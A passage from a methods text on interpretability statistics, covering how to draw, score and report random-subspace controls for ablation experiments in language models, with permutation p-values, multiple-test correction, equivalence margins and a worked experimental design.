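Eftekharizadeh interprets a failed test only as "not established" for the tested direction, layer and measure. A test can fail, for example, because the measure is too coarse to detect an effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 comparisons of written explanations showed exactly zero effect, because the deletion rarely changed which token the model ranked first. The deletion may still have changed the model's probabilities.

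A strong positive control also provides little evidence that a test can detect weak effects. *SteerCheck*'s full criterion requires a steering vector to beat all three kinds of control, both on average and on the items where it works least well. Vectors that make a model continue English text in French passed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the criterion can be met. But a change of language is a much larger effect than most ablations produce. *SteerCheck* therefore recommends also testing directions with known degrees of alignment to the target and reporting how much alignment the test needs to detect an effect. Its own calibration covered only the average effect, so the sensitivity of the full criterion is unknown.

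## Drawing, scoring and reporting the random controls

Even a suitable control can give misleading results if the experimenter draws it only once or divides by an effect close to zero. The number of draws limits how small a p-value can be, and the choice of summary can make the same measurements look decisive or unremarkable.

### Drawing the subspaces

For a target subspace of rank k in a layer of width d, drawing and applying a rank-matched control takes four steps:

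1. Fill a matrix of d rows and k columns with independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Make its columns perpendicular and of length one, for example with a QR decomposition, and call the result Q.
3. Run the model with h − QQᵀh in place of h, at the same layers, token positions and strength as the target ablation. If the target ablation inserts a mean or a fitted constant, insert the control's own equivalent.
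4. Measure the damage on the same inputs as for the target, then start again with new random numbers.

A Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction, so this procedure is equally likely to produce any subspace of rank k. Step 2 is needed because a raw Gaussian column in a 4,096-wide layer has a length of about 64, so subtracting GGᵀh with the raw matrix G would subtract about 4,096 times the intended amount of each component.

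If a control ablation fails to run, the results look the same as if it had run and done no harm. Ablation code usually attaches a function, called a hook, to a layer. Nadaf counted how often the hook fired and rejected any run in which it never fired.

If an ablation covers several layers, the control's subspaces should relate to one another across layers as the target's do, because independent draws at each layer remove more of an early contribution than one shared subspace does. Zhang and colleagues deleted the same direction at every chosen layer of Chameleon-7B, so the closest control also reuses one random direction. In the Qwen3-VL models, they fitted a separate direction at each layer.

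Directions fitted to one concept at different layers may overlap. In that case, applying the same random rotation to all the target subspaces preserves the angles between layers, which neither one shared draw nor independent draws would do. If the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the target subspaces, the basis at layer i can be written as BCᵢ. The control basis at layer i is then RCᵢ, where R is a random orthonormal matrix of the same shape as B. Each control subspace is uniformly random. For Nadaf's three subspaces of rank at most 4, B and R would have at most 12 columns.

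### Subspaces, training runs and inputs

The effect of a random control can vary greatly between draws. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) measured this variation for attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, rather than for subspaces. The task was to complete repeated pairs of tokens, so if the pair A B had appeared earlier and A appeared again, the correct prediction was B. Xu deleted heads that seemed to perform this task and, as a control, deleted randomly chosen heads instead, matching the number deleted in each layer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after random deletion for Xu's original draw and eight more.

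| Model | Intact model | First draw | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.75–1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.49 | 3.85–15.60 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 8.20 | 0.65–28.30 |

In OLMo, one draw would have been enough. In Pythia, the first draw raised accuracy ninefold, and Xu could not find a consistent cause. Xu recommends at least five draws when the random effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one adequate when the effect is small. But a small effect in one draw does not show that other draws would have small effects. Accuracy in Pythia ranged from under 1% to 36% across draws, and a single draw near 4% would not have revealed this. Xu's figures may not carry over to subspaces, because a layer has only a few heads with distinct roles, whereas a random subspace mixes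 small parts of everything in the layer.

Repeating the training with one fixed subspace, as Nadaf did, doesn't replace drawing new subspaces. Suppose damage has a standard deviation of 3 points between subspaces and 1 point between training runs. Three runs with one subspace would differ by about 1 point, so the estimated standard error of the null baseline would be about 0.6. The true standard error would be 3.1, because all three runs share the same subspace. Using a new subspace for each of the three runs would reduce it to 1.8, and the spread between runs would then reflect the variation between subspaces.

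The choice of inputs is another source of variation. Researchers often estimate it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws inputs from the test set with replacement and recomputes the result. The bootstrap should resample whole prompts, because several answers to one prompt are not independent. Nadaf's main comparisons used 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, about 25 per prompt. If all answers to a prompt received the same score, treating them as independent would make the standard error about five times too small. Grouping answers by prompt can also change whether a result counts as significant. In Nadaf's test of a constraint on weight updates, the p-value was 0.033 with 195 test items counted separately and 0.052 with the items grouped into 75 prompts.

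A bootstrap over inputs estimates how much the result might vary across prompts, but not across random subspaces. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the interval over inputs separately from the comparison with random directions. Running every subspace on every input gives one set of measurements that is enough to estimate both kinds of variation.

### The permutation p-value

Suppose the experimenter has drawn N random subspaces, and b of them do at least as much damage as the target. The one-sided p-value is

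p = (b + 1)/(N + 1)

The 1s added in the p-value (b + 1)/(N + 1) count the target itself alongside the N random draws, b of which ranked at least as high as the target. If the target were another random subspace, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of it placing at least as high as it did would be at most (b + 1)/(N + 1). Without the added 1s, a target that ranked above every draw would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

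| Random draws | Smallest possible p-value | Largest plausible share of subspaces as damaging as the target, if no draw is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.6% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% upper limit. With 20 draws, a target that does more damage than all of them is barely significant at the 0.05 level, and up to one in seven random subspaces might still do as much damage. Jiang used 500 random directions. For the energy-matched controls, Jiang generated 10,000 candidates and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's. The probe direction beat all 200 in every case, so each p-value was 0.005, the minimum possible with 200 controls.

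### The normal approximation

Some studies avoid this minimum by assuming that random results follow a normal distribution. They subtract the random mean from the target's effect, divide by the random standard deviation, and convert this z-score to a p-value. In Zhang and colleagues' energy-matched test on Chameleon-7B, none of 20 random directions had as large an effect as the target, so the permutation p-value is 0.048. The z-score was 4.80, and the paper also reports p < 0.0001 under a normal approximation.

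A z-score of 4.80 corresponds to a normal p-value of about 0.0000008. That figure comes mostly from the assumed shape of the distribution, since 20 draws contain almost no information about events that rare. Allowing for the uncertainty in a mean and standard deviation estimated from 20 draws raises the p-value to about 0.00008, still assuming a normal distribution.

Damage from ablating random directions can be far from normally distributed. Suppose the damage is proportional to the share of one fixed activation that a single random direction removes. Most directions remove very little and a few remove a lot, so a result at least 4.80 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 0.005, thousands of times higher than under a normal distribution. At rank 64 the distribution is closer to normal, but the probability is still about 0.00005. For example, Xu's first random draw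 on Pythia was 3.4 standard deviations above the mean of the other eight, which would give a p-value of 0.0003 under a normal distribution.

A z-score can also be very large because the random results barely vary. Zhang and colleagues report a z-score of 262.5 for Qwen3-VL-32B, attribute its size to this small variation, and use it only as pass-or-fail evidence. For another model, they report a z-score of 48.8 from five random directions, which are too few for a permutation p-value below 0.17.

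### Correcting for several tests

An experimenter who tests many layers or concepts will probably find a few small p-values by chance. Holm's correction limits the probability of any false positive among m tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is smaller than the one before it to match. The correction doesn't require independent tests, so the experimenter can reuse the same random subspaces in all of them.

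The correction increases the number of draws an experiment needs. With 20 draws and eight tests, a target that beats every draw in one test has a corrected p-value of 0.38. For that result to reach 0.05 by itself, an experiment with m tests needs at least 20m − 1 draws, or 159 for eight tests.

Jiang corrected eight tests, covering two tasks, two models and two kinds of control, and reports that every corrected p-value was at most 0.02. That is about the lowest bound possible with the number of draws used. If four tests used 500 draws and four used 200, their smallest possible p-values would be 0.002 and 0.005. Multiplying the smallest of the eight by eight gives 0.016, and multiplying the fifth smallest by four gives 0.020.

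Nadaf's rule is to correct together the tests from which the researcher could have picked the most favourable result. A single hypothesis fixed in advance needs no correction for unrelated tests. A claim that requires the target to beat every one of several controls also needs no correction, because the researcher cannot choose among the comparisons.

### Difference, ratio, percentile or curve

The table gives two summaries of Jiang's results, which compare INLP with deletion of a random subspace of the same rank. Each drop in accuracy is expressed as a share of the accuracy above chance.

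| Task and model | Directions deleted | Drop, INLP | Drop, random | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.945 | 0.001 | 0.944 | 945 |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 0.968 | 0.039 | 0.929 | 25 |
| Dyck, transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.791 | 22 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 | 0.346 | 1.6 |

The first two rows show nearly the same result, an almost complete loss from the targeted ablation and almost none from the random one, but their ratios differ by a factor of 38. The first ratio is also unstable, because a random drop that rounds to 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which puts the ratio between 630 and 1,890. If the random drop were zero, the ratio would be undefined. Henry's specificity ratio, which grew with the width of the layer, had the same weakness.

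Nadaf reports a ratio only if the interval for its denominator excludes zero. Putting the larger effect in the denominator can also make the ratio more stable. Nadaf's ratio of 0.007 divides the random effect by the large targeted effect, so it would stay near zero even if the random effect changed by a fraction of a point.

The difference stays finite and keeps the units of the measurement, so it is usually the better main summary. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for vectors added to activations, subtracting the average effect of five random vectors of the same length from the effect of the vector under test. The paper's intervals come from resampling groups of test items while keeping the five vectors fixed, so they do not show how much the result would change with five others. A difference can mislead near the limits of a scale. In the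 last row of the table, INLP could not have beaten random deletion by more than about 0.41, because random deletion had already removed 0.586 of the accuracy above chance.

The percentile, meaning the share of random draws that do less damage than the target, does not depend on the scale of measurement, but it also doesn't show the size of the effect. In a wide layer, a target that lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points can be at the 100th percentile if none of the 500 random directions lowers it by more than 0.1. A report should therefore also give the difference in damage between the target and the random draws.

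The whole deletion curve shows whether a result depends on the chosen rank, as it does on Dyck. Using nested subspaces, where each larger subspace contains the smaller ones, makes the random curve smoother and takes less computation. The experimenter orthonormalises one large Gaussian matrix column by column and uses its first 1, 4, 16 or more columns, which span a uniformly random subspace at each rank. The experimenter should choose the rank for the main test in advance, because picking the rank with the widest gap afterwards is equivalent to running many tests and reporting the best.

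### When the difference is not significant

A large p-value does not show that the target and its controls do equal damage. With 18 or fewer draws, the permutation p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however much damage the targeted ablation does. To claim that the difference is negligible, an experimenter has to state in advance how large a difference would matter, a limit called the equivalence margin. The claim holds at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. If the claim is only that the target does no more damage than random, just the upper end of the interval has to be below the margin.

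Nadaf used a stricter version, with 95% intervals and a margin of 0.4 standard deviations, to test whether a weight edit reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray bad characters. The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, inside the margin, when Nadaf counted each test item separately. It extended beyond the margin when Nadaf grouped the items by prompt, and Nadaf no longer claimed that the difference was negligible.

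The choice of margin also affects what can be concluded from Nadaf's random control in the persona experiment. Deleting the random subspace gave a rate of misaligned answers 0.993 times the rate without any deletion, with an interval from 0.924 to 1.070. This would support a claim that the random deletion changed the rate by less than 10%, but not a claim that it changed the rate by less than 5%. The interval reflects variation between prompts, so any such claim would apply only to the one subspace Nadaf drew.

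### A worked design

The following design combines the methods above, uses illustrative numbers, and does not come from any one study. A researcher has fitted 64 directions for a concept at one middle layer of a model with width 4,096. The researcher measures damage as the rise in cross-entropy loss on 500 passages of 200 tokens that involve the concept. A second set of 500 passages does not involve it.

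Ablating a random subspace of rank 64 removes 1.6% of an activation's squared length on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and turns the activation by about 7°. Suppose ablating the target subspace removes 10%, which is 6.4 times the random average. A random subspace would need about 410 directions to remove as much. A rank-64 control could produce a change of the same size if its ablation strength were raised to 2.5, but this would reverse the components that the ablation is meant to delete. The researcher therefore uses three sets of controls.

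| Control | Draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace, rank 64 | 500 | 0.002 |
| Random subspace, rank 410, equal average energy | 199 | 0.005 |
| Subspace refitted to shuffled labels, rank 64 | 199 | 0.005 |

The researcher records the energy that each shuffled-label subspace removes, because refitting does not guarantee that it matches the energy the target subspace removes. Running the target and all 898 controls once on the concept passages means processing about 90 million tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes roughly an hour on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Measuring written answers instead of loss would take much longer. If the researcher tested ten layers, 199 draws per layer would be just enough to reach a corrected p-value of 0.05.

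For the deletion curve, the researcher draws 20 sequences of nested random subspaces and measures each at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 410, 1,024 and 2,048. The target's curve stops at rank 64, where the main test is done. The random curve shows whether deleting 64 random directions is still nearly harmless in this layer.

The researcher also runs a refit check and a positive control. If the positive control raises the loss by 0.50, they might set the equivalence margin at a tenth of that, 0.05, before running the target ablation.

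| Result | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|
| The target beats the rank-64 random controls but not the rank-410 ones | These directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but the energy they hold could explain it |
| It beats both random controls but not the shuffled-label ones | Neither rank nor average energy explains the damage, but the same fitting procedure finds equally damaging directions without the true labels |
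| It beats all three, but a new probe still reads the concept | The model depends on these directions, but the experiment has not tested whether it needs the concept |
| It beats all three, and a new probe is at chance | The model depends on a subspace that holds the concept's linearly readable form at this layer, and the controls do not explain the damage |
| It does not beat the rank-64 controls, the upper limit of the difference is below 0.05, a new probe is at chance, and the positive control works | Removing the concept's linearly readable form does at most 0.05 more damage than removing a random subspace of the same rank |
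| It does not beat the rank-64 controls, and the interval extends past 0.05 | The result is inconclusive |
| The rank-64 random controls do severe damage themselves | The rank is too high for a clear comparison, and the researcher should try a smaller target |

The researcher uses the second set of passages, which do not involve the concept, to check whether a positive result is specific to the concept. If deleting the target raises the loss as much on these passages as on those that do involve it, the model depends on the deleted directions for text in general, and the researcher cannot attribute the damage to the concept.
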